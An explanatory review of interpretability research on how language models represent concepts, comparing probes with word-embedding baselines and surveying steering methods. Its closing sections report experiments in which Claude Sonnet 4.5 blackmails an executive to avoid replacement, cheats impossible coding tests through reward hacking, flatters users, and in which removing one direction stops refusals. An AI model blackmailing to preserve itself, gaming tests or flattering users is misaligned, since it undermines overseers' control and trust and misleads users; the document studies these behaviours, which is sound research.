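The proofs apply to word embeddings, which learn only from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with activations in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. They estimated σ from Wikipedia, not from the model. The months formed a circle in the right order, and the years formed the predicted open curve. US states varied along broad geographical patterns, as they do in static embeddings.

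The comparison with Gemma is mainly visual, and some results don't fit the theory. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have more similar activations than the theory predicts. For the states, the largest direction of variation reflected whether a name had two tokens, as "New York" does, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. "May" lies off the circle when it appears alone, presumably because it is also a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, its activation moves into place on the circle over successive layers, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain.

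### Removing the sentences that join two months

The months form a circle even without direct data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues simulated the loss of every sentence that joins two months by setting all the month–month entries in the Wikipedia co-occurrence table to chance level. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words in the table. They found that the months still formed a circle in the right order, with dot products close to the co-occurrences they had erased.

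The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The researchers model this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. In this case it is the time of year, t. Each word i has its own peak season tᵢ, and g describes how its frequency rises near that peak and falls away from it:

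P(i at time t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Assume that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of one another. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the interval between the two peaks. The symmetry is now a consequence of the seasons rather than an assumption about word counts.

As a rough model, suppose the year has two halves, winter and summer. "December" and "ski" each occur at 1.5 times their average rate in winter and 0.5 times in summer, and "beach" has the reverse pattern. "December" and "ski" then appear together at (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times the chance rate, and "December" and "beach" at 0.75 times. These rates are enough to place "December" in winter, even if no sentence mentions another month.

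The last step of the proof shows that with enough seasonal words, the erasure is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors, so the circle stays. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased block always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. The limit on dimensions matters because embeddings with as many dimensions as words could match the altered table exactly, including the erased block.

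A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without month–month co-occurrences, the months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

These experiments used word embeddings, not a retrained language model, but they weaken a common argument that language models reason. A model that correctly relates two things its training text never mentions together may still be relying on association, because both appear with the same other words.

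### Chords and stars

Months have the symmetry of a wheel with twelve positions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. If rearranging a family of words in certain ways leaves their co-occurrences unchanged, the mathematics of those rearrangements determines which shapes the embeddings can take, and the text determines how large each shape is.

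One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Their symmetries are transposition, which shifts every note by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. A table of chord co-occurrences that obeys these symmetries exactly has 19 independent numbers instead of 300, yet it accounts for 82% of the variation in Bach's co-occurrences. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and on the main pair of circles the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98. Neighbours on these circles are a fifth apart, like C and G, rather than a semitone. Symmetry explains the circles, but the order of the chords around them depends on which chords composers tend to use together.

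The other new test concerned stars. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models' activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere, arranged roughly as the objects appear in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations should also contain finer wave patterns over the sphere, and found them in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the best-fitting sphere matched the true positions of 188 objects with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. The angle between two objects accounted for about half of the variation in how similar their activations were.

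They then looked for text from which a model could have learned this. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky. In four stargazing guides with only 131,000 words between them, co-occurrence did reflect the sphere, though more faintly, with an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. The researchers chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts tracked true positions, so the result shows that suitable text exists but not that Mistral learned the sky from it. The theorems again cover only word embeddings.

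### Context moves concepts

In a language model, unlike a static embedding, a word's position depends on its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how far and in which direction context moves about 1,000 words, as part of a study of 23 models, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed each word in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that drew attention to things such as its category or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in the new context minus its activation in the neutral one.

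Context displaced words by different amounts and in different directions. The largest direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in these displacements, whereas one direction would account for all of them if context added the same vector to every word. The displacements were also related to meaning. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in four models), and concrete words moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest but appeared at every depth tested.

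Different models also move words in related ways. Hu and colleagues used the similarities among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words would move in three models from other developers. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities. The layout of concepts in one language model also matched the layout in another more closely than it matched static embeddings. The researchers take this to mean that the models share more than co-occurrence statistics. That conclusion holds for co-occurrence between pairs of words, but models trained on much the same text could still learn the same, more complicated statistics about words in context.

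### A new map from a single prompt

A prompt can also arrange a model's representations of words in a way unrelated to their usual meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long sequence by stepping repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama 3.1 8B only the sequence. The average activations for the words showed no grid early in the sequence, but after several hundred words they formed one, and the model mostly predicted valid next steps.

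Old meanings can persist alongside new ones. When the researchers arranged the days of the week around a ring in a shuffled order, the usual Monday-to-Sunday loop remained in the two largest directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

Distances between neighbouring words on the grid reached their minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park, Lee and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is two attention mechanisms that together copy earlier word pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, so copying always produces a valid step.

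The first half of this circuit, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding word to the current word's activation. Averaged over many occurrences, the activations for "apple" and its neighbours therefore each contain a little of the other. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each one the average of its neighbours, and got a grid. In Llama, switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads disrupted the grid and cut accuracy from about 90% to 30%. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads, the second half of the circuit, cut accuracy to about 40% but left the grid intact, so the model can represent the grid and still do badly at the task.

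Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, then deleted the three directions that contained most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while deleting three random directions had no effect, so the map is more than a by-product. But the deleted directions also hold traces of neighbouring words, which could help the model name a neighbour even if it never uses the map's layout.

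Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and structure both play a part. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in the activations at the same time, in separate directions. They also transferred a late activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. This is limited evidence for structure, because the grid prompt was long enough to include almost every such pair, and the transferred activation could contain the result of copying them.

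*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that is harder to explain by copying. Each position on a hidden grid produced one of four words at random, and the model came to expect valid steps between words that had never appeared side by side. A rule that only repeats earlier pairs can't produce this result, but the kind of association that links "ski" and "December" can, because words from the same hidden position appear near the same words. Karkada and colleagues suggest that models compute co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself, in which case the grid would arise in a similar way to the circle of months but would be temporary.

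### A map the model may not use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a map learned in context for a different task. After a walk across a grid of words, the researchers gave examples that paired each word with the one two steps away, then asked for a new pair. Four open models scored about 40% at best, although their activations contained the grid, which the paper calls largely "inert". Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule itself.

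Worked examples can get a model to use a map that would otherwise stay inert. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put worked examples before the question, each with its own walk and a different assignment of words to grid positions. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested. A probe could read the map from the activations equally well with and without the examples, but with them the map lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those it had occupied before. Deleting the map from these new directions did more damage, relative to deleting random directions, than deleting it had done without the examples. The examples therefore made the models rely on the map more without making it any clearer.

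A shape that a model learns from text statistics can still be part of a world model, because something in the world may have caused those statistics. People ski in winter, so they write about skiing and December together, and a model that compresses enough of this writing recovers the order of the months. The resulting circle of months can come entirely from word counts and still reflect the actual year. But the model may not use the circle to reason about months. It might find the month five after November by moving around the circle, or it might recall the answer from similar sentences, and the circle would be in its activations either way. To tell which, researchers have to move the activation to another point on the circle and check whether the answer changes to match, as they have done with days of the week.

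## How much could word association alone explain?

If word counts can put the months in order, they may also explain other structures that researchers find in language models. A direct test is to repeat an experiment on static word embeddings and see how much of the result remains. In 2026, several researchers did this for well-known findings, including the claim that language models contain a map of the world.

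### A map inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, then tested it on places left out of the training. They did the same for 37,539 historical figures and their years of death, and for four other sets of places and dates.

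The score for such a probe is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. With Llama-2 70B, the probe scored 0.91 on places and 0.84 on years of death. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and were higher for larger models.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world, and took their results as evidence for the second. A linear probe did almost as well as a more flexible one, rewording the prompt usually made little difference, and probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type. They called the representations they found basic ingredients of a world model. They only conjectured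 that a fuller causal model is built on them.

They also raised the possibility that Llama-2 has a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe could then learn from its training examples that the direction for France goes with about 47 degrees north, and the map would be in the probe, not the model. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The error for the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put the country on the correct side of the map but in the wrong spot, and they called this weak evidence for a real map.

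Other researchers had already recovered the rough locations of cities from word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark discounted this work because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not try word embeddings on their own 39,585 places.

### The same probe on fixed word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark on the same places and people. With three sets of static embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark's figures for Llama-2 7B were 0.88 and 0.79.

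The embeddings do this well because vocabulary varies from place to place. In GloVe, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places lie closer to "UCLA" and "Anaheim". A probe can estimate longitude by combining many such associations.

Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, which is that "Washington" has the same vector whether it means the president, the state or the city. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The results below cover only the places and people that have such a vector:

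| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
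| Llama-2 7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2's on year of death. But their median error in location is 2,448 km, more than twice Pythia's and far above Llama-2's 758 km. The two measures can differ this much because R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses can cancel out many small improvements.

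The entity vectors also have two advantages. The place names come from Wikipedia, and Barenholtz gives the probe the vector for the correct Washington, whereas Llama-2 has to work out from the name which Washington is meant. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's score once the right entity is known.

### The right country, or the right place within it

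Guesses can get a high R² with very little geographic information. Suppose one country has places at latitudes 10 and 12, and another has places at 50 and 52. Guessing 11 for both places in the first country and 51 for both in the second gives an R² of 0.998, without any information about which place in each country is further north. In the real data, guessing each country's average gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Guessing the average for a person's century gives almost 1.

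Barenholtz finds that most of Llama-2's lead over GloVe comes from picking the right country or century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is only 0.35 for Llama-2, against 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the variation in the probe's predictions within countries had lowered the score.

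That finding is weaker evidence against the map than it sounds. For the historical figures, 99.6% of the variation in year of death lies between centuries, so nearly any improvement has to come from predicting the century better. And training a probe to minimise total error does little to make it get local positions right. Barenholtz also subtracted everything in Llama-2's activations that could be predicted from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. This probe ordered places within countries much better, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also subtracting what averaged word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about local geography that the first probe mostly missed and that the averaged word vectors don't explain.

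A harder test leaves a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Every set of vectors failed it, with R² below zero throughout (−0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2). But a probe trained without the Americas has few examples far west of Greenwich and must extrapolate to those longitudes. The failure shows that the probe didn't find coordinates that extend to unseen regions, but the model may still have them. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history instead, the static vectors failed again, but Pythia scored 0.11 and Llama-2 0.19, which is weak evidence of a timeline that the static vectors lack.

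Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2 7B, and the strongest claims are about larger models. The comparison also doesn't cover causal effects. Gurnee and Tegmark found a little evidence of these in Llama-2 7B, where fixing one neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a common scale for such comparisons. The floor is how well one can predict the property from simple information about the input, which the researcher specifies in advance. The ceiling is how well one can predict it from the whole input. Headroom is the gap between them, and a probe's score becomes a share of that gap:

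share of headroom recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's own experiment shows why the ceiling matters. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. On a new kind of data, the score of a probe for a quantity involved in this calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the answer, not because the model's representation had become worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data.

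Nobody can calculate how well a place's name determines its coordinates, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for language models. This can only lower the share.

Neither Garg nor Barenholtz applied the formula to the latitude scores in the table above, where Llama-2 7B scores 0.89. With averaged GloVe vectors as the floor, the share is (0.89 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 79%. With entity vectors as the floor, it is (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or 48%. The model and probe are the same in both cases, so a share of headroom means little unless the floor is stated with it. Entity vectors are also a strict floor, because they include the identity of the place, which may not be clear from the name alone.

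### Which published claims clear the floor?

For Gurnee and Tegmark's data, Garg built a floor from spelling alone, by counting every sequence of two to four characters in each name. The scores below are for Llama-2 70B:

| What the probe predicts | Spelling floor (R²) | Probe score (R²) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
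| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Year of death | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Date of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

Spelling alone predicts the locations of places worldwide surprisingly well. Some entries name a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and an ending such as "-shire" strongly suggests England. The probe still closes most of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score, so the claim about places worldwide holds, as does the one about the United States, but the one about New York does not. Names there often contain a borough or a number, and the probe on Llama-2 7B scored 0.22, below the spelling baseline.

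Garg also re-examined work by Marks and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a direction in Llama-2's activations separates true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier using only word and character counts was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's success there adds almost no evidence for their claim. Transfer between topics is better evidence. When Garg trained the count-based classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%, or chance, while the original probes had reached 97%. Word and character counts therefore don't explain that transfer, but the probes transferred poorly in other cases. Probes trained on statements about which cities are in which countries were 75% accurate on the negated versions in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter model.

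The claim about user demographics has the weakest support. In 2024, Chen and colleagues predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predictions from word and character counts are 92% to 98% accurate on the same conversations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contains many clues to that attribute. The model may still represent its users, but these scores don't establish that it does. In Garg's fourth case, a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe beats the baseline for one way of describing the board, but only a more flexible probe does so for another.

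### The argument over a pain direction

The dispute extends to inner states. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 100 sentences about painful situations, from injury to humiliation, and 100 control sentences, some of which were about fear or other unpleasant things. They found a pain direction in each of 25 open models by subtracting the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences.

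The AUC measures how well the direction separates pain sentences from controls. It is the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. On sentences that weren't used to build the direction, the models' AUCs were between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz repeated this test with averaged word vectors and got AUCs between 0.85 and 0.88.

The static vectors also reproduced a result that had seemed to distinguish pain from fear. In the language models, the pain and fear directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, but the pain direction came from subtracting controls that included fear. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by subtracting neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. It rose similarly in the static vectors, to between 0.54 and 0.61.

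In a new version of their paper at the end of October, Tagliabue and colleagues replied with an embedding baseline of their own. It separated pain from the controls about as well as Barenholtz's had, but lacked other properties of the pain direction. They had built the direction twice, once from natural sentences and once from rigid templates. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models and only 0.14 to 0.30 in the embeddings.

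They also compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model with ones in which the user is suffering. In the language models, mistreatment scored about one standard deviation higher on the pain direction. In the four embeddings, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

Insults and grief involve different subjects, so the topic might explain the gap. To test this, the researchers reversed the insults, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, by about half of the amount it had risen above neutral conversations. The words were nearly the same, so wording alone can't explain the drop, but it may explain some of the remaining rise.

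Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that statistical correlations between words can't account for these properties. Their evidence supports this for averages of word vectors, which discard word order and therefore who is insulting whom. But a model could also learn associations between a whole situation and a reply, such as from dialogue in which people often sound hurt after "You're an idiot" and comforting after "I'm an idiot". They took their readings just before the model's reply and acknowledge that this can't distinguish the model's own pain from the pain of whoever speaks next.

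### Emotions without emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from stories, and told the model writing them never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Barenholtz tested how effective this rule is, using 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. A story about despair can avoid the word "despair" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a divorce.

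The result also holds outside machine-written stories. On a large set of Reddit comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym for one lowered the static vectors' AUC by only about 0.01.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used a stricter set of 96 short scenes, which a clinical psychologist wrote to convey emotion without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a photo. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, a probe distinguished these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, starting from early layers. It didn't classify vivid scenes with no emotional content as emotional. When the task was to pick the right one of eight emotions, scores were 1% to 7% lower on texts without emotion words than on texts with them. In four of the six models, though, the activations clustered more by whether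 a text used emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

Keeman concludes that the models do more than spot keywords. The data support that but don't rule out word association, because the comparison was with lists of emotional words, and Barenholtz's stories show how much the other words reveal. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a larger set released a month later, comes closer to ruling it out by pairing each of 192 emotional scenes with a neutral version. In one scene, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%. Even so, a simple sentiment scorer that adds up word ratings told the two sets apart better than chance, because the emotional scenes contain more words like "death" and "violations". Running static embeddings on these pairs would give a proper baseline for word association.

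Word association can explain much less when a test changes only one number. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in their Tylenol messages, and the reading for "afraid" rose with it. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reports the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the reading also rises with hours spent without food or drink. Changing one number barely moves the average of a message's word vectors, and whether 8,000 is alarming depends on whether it counts milligrams or steps. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't address this kind of test.

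### Is the rest just richer association?

Language models usually beat the static embedding baseline, and the disagreement is over why. Barenholtz replies that their lead may also come from learned associations. Static embeddings capture word use crudely, since they learn from far less text and ignore context. A system that learned associations between whole contexts would do better without having a map or a timeline. Gangloff found that concept vectors barely encode which of two concepts is more general. This fits Barenholtz's view, since co-occurrence is the same in both directions, although a probe could recover which concept is more general from the activations.

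The counter-reply is that the rival readings predict exactly this kind of context-dependent computation. A model of the world has to determine which Washington a sentence is about, who is insulting whom, and whether a dose is dangerous. If "association" covers all of this because the model learned it from text, no probe result could count against the structured-association reading. That reading can be tested only if its supporters specify in advance what association can't do, as they would by setting a floor.

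Sensitivity to context doesn't establish a world model either, because a system that had memorised many longer phrases would have it too. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a story could put a café called Little Paris in Tokyo, and a probe for location could show whether the activations encode Tokyo or Paris. If they encode Tokyo, the next step is to change the location in the activations and see whether the model's directions to the café change.

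## What happens to the output when a concept is changed?

Researchers can change a concept inside a model, such as the location of the café in Tokyo, in four main ways. They can add a vector to an activation, remove a direction from it, replace part of it with the matching part of an activation from another text, or edit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses for every text.

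### Adding a vector or removing a direction

Adding a concept vector, or steering, can be written as:

new activation = old activation + c × v

Here v has length 1 and c sets the strength. In the earlier two-number example, activations averaged (−1, 1) for sad stories and (3, 1) for happy ones, so adding 4 × (1, 0) changes the sad average into the happy one. Researchers often give the strength as a fraction of an activation's typical length. If the vector is at a right angle to the activation, a strength of 0.05 rotates the activation by about 3 degrees, and 0.5 rotates it by about 27 degrees.

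If adding a concept's vector to the activations changes the output in the expected way, the later layers respond to that direction. But the model may never produce the altered activations on ordinary text, and a large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output somehow. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control.

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. Researchers measure how far the activation extends along v and subtract that amount, which is called projecting the direction out:

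new activation = old activation − (old activation · v) × v

For the happy average, (3, 1), and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so subtracting 3v leaves (0, 1). The part of the vector at a right angle to v doesn't change. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others in which removing a single direction stopped a model from refusing requests.

Setting a concept's value to 0 isn't always neutral. In the example, the average over all emotions is 1 along the "happy" direction and the average for sad stories is −1, so a value of 0 leaves the model halfway between average and sad. Setting it to the average, 1, would avoid this. A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in other directions.

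### Swapping activations and editing weights

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a run on another text. In one test, which Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a model reads "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and, separately, the same sentence about Tokyo. If researchers think that direction v encodes the country, they can move only that part from one run to the other:

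new activation = Paris activation + ((Tokyo activation − Paris activation) · v) × v

The model should now answer "Japan", but it should still answer "Europe" when asked which continent Paris is in. This is a stricter test than steering because the model must give a particular answer while its other answers stay the same. The inserted value also comes from a real run, although it may never occur naturally in combination with the rest of the activation.

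The choice of layer matters too. Near the end of the network, the Tokyo activation may already contain the answer "Japan". Moving that activation would then only copy the answer, without showing how the model computed it.

These changes last for a single run, whereas editing weights changes the model's behaviour on every text. Suppose one matrix in the model receives the input k for "spider" and outputs a vector that leads to "eight". Researchers want it to output t, which leads to "six". The smallest edit that achieves this also affects every other input x:

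new output for x = old output for x + (t − old output for k) × (k · x) / (k · k)

When x is k, the fraction is 1 and the output is t. If an input is at a right angle to k, its output doesn't change. If an input has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, its output changes by 60% as much, so an edit to the concept of spiders may also affect scorpions. Within one matrix, then, the closeness of two inputs determines how much of the effect they share, although later layers can amplify or cancel it.

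A successful edit shows that changing the edited weights is enough to change the answer, but not that the original fact was stored in them, since editing other weights might also have overridden it.

### Ten clusters of emotions

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from April 2026, goes from clusters all the way to behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues used k-means to sort the 171 emotion vectors that they had built from stories. They tried several numbers of clusters and reported these ten, which Claude named:

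| Cluster | Emotions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant joy | 20 | happy, blissful, excited |
| Peaceful contentment | 9 | calm, patient, safe |
| Compassionate gratitude | 15 | loving, kind, thankful |
| Competitive pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed |
| Vigilant suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
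| Hostile anger | 25 | angry, hostile, stubborn |
| Fear and overwhelm | 41 | afraid, nervous, amazed |
| Despair and shame | 32 | desperate, sad, nostalgic |

The two largest directions of variation among the vectors account for 26% and 15% of the variance. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the largest direction correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and positions along the second largest correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is).

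The researchers don't find these clusters surprising. They expect a simple embedding model to show similar structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone, and averaged word vectors can classify such stories well above chance. The clusters are therefore mainly a check that the emotion vectors are sensible. Stronger evidence comes from testing what the emotion vectors respond to and what happens when researchers add them.

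Sofroniew and colleagues report that in the Tylenol test described earlier, the reading for "calm" fell as the reading for "afraid" rose. In a second version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in later layers the reading for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the last token before the model's reply. The user sounds cheerful at both doses, so the reading reflects the danger rather than the mood of the message.

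A simple steering test checked whether the vectors had encoded the plots of the stories. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model still replied that the conversation had only just begun and didn't invent events from the stories, though its tone sometimes matched the added emotion.

### Choosing between two activities

For the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model which activity it would prefer and took the answer with the higher score. They used these choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

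Before any steering, activities with stronger "blissful" activation tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), and those with stronger "hostile" activation tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). The researchers then added an emotion vector, at strength 0.5, to the words of half the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with an equally rated one would now win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering, or 15% after "hostile" steering.

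They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference beforehand, the more steering with it changed the ratings (r = 0.85), so the activation measurements predicted the effects of steering well.

How pleasant each emotion is may explain much of this. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more positively that emotion tended to correlate with preference (r = 0.76). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the model's choices depend on finer distinctions, such as the one between bliss and pride.

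Steering this strongly can also change how the model interprets an activity. When the researchers added "blissful" at strength 0.3 and asked the model about defrauding elderly people, its output described this as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, the output no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. Some of the rise in ratings could therefore come from the model misinterpreting the activity, and the researchers warn that strong steering may confuse it.

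Readings from the activations correlated with preference about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in a band of middle layers. The model therefore contained information about preference at layers where changing it made little difference to the output.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Much weaker steering was enough to change the model's behaviour in other tests. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario.

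Another set of tests asks for code that must meet impossible requirements, such as adding up a long list faster than Python can. The model can report the problem, or it can cheat by using a formula that works only because the test lists contain evenly spaced numbers. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and for the list task:

| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
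|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers increased "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as they increased "calm" over the same range.

Two comparisons suggest that these effects aren't just the result of disturbing the model. Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, whereas general damage would probably push the rate of blackmail the same way. Other emotions had different effects. Both "happy" and "sad" lowered the rate, so a more negative mood isn't enough to cause blackmail.

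A lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. Strengthening "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strongly reducing "calm" often had the same result.

The text doesn't always show the change either. With less "calm", the model's written reasoning on the list task contained outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. With more "desperate", the model cheated just as often, but its reasoning looked composed and showed no sign of the added desperation.

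The same vectors affected sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made replies more sycophantic, while subtracting them made replies less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the reply suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With "loving" at +0.1, the reply called the paintings a gift.

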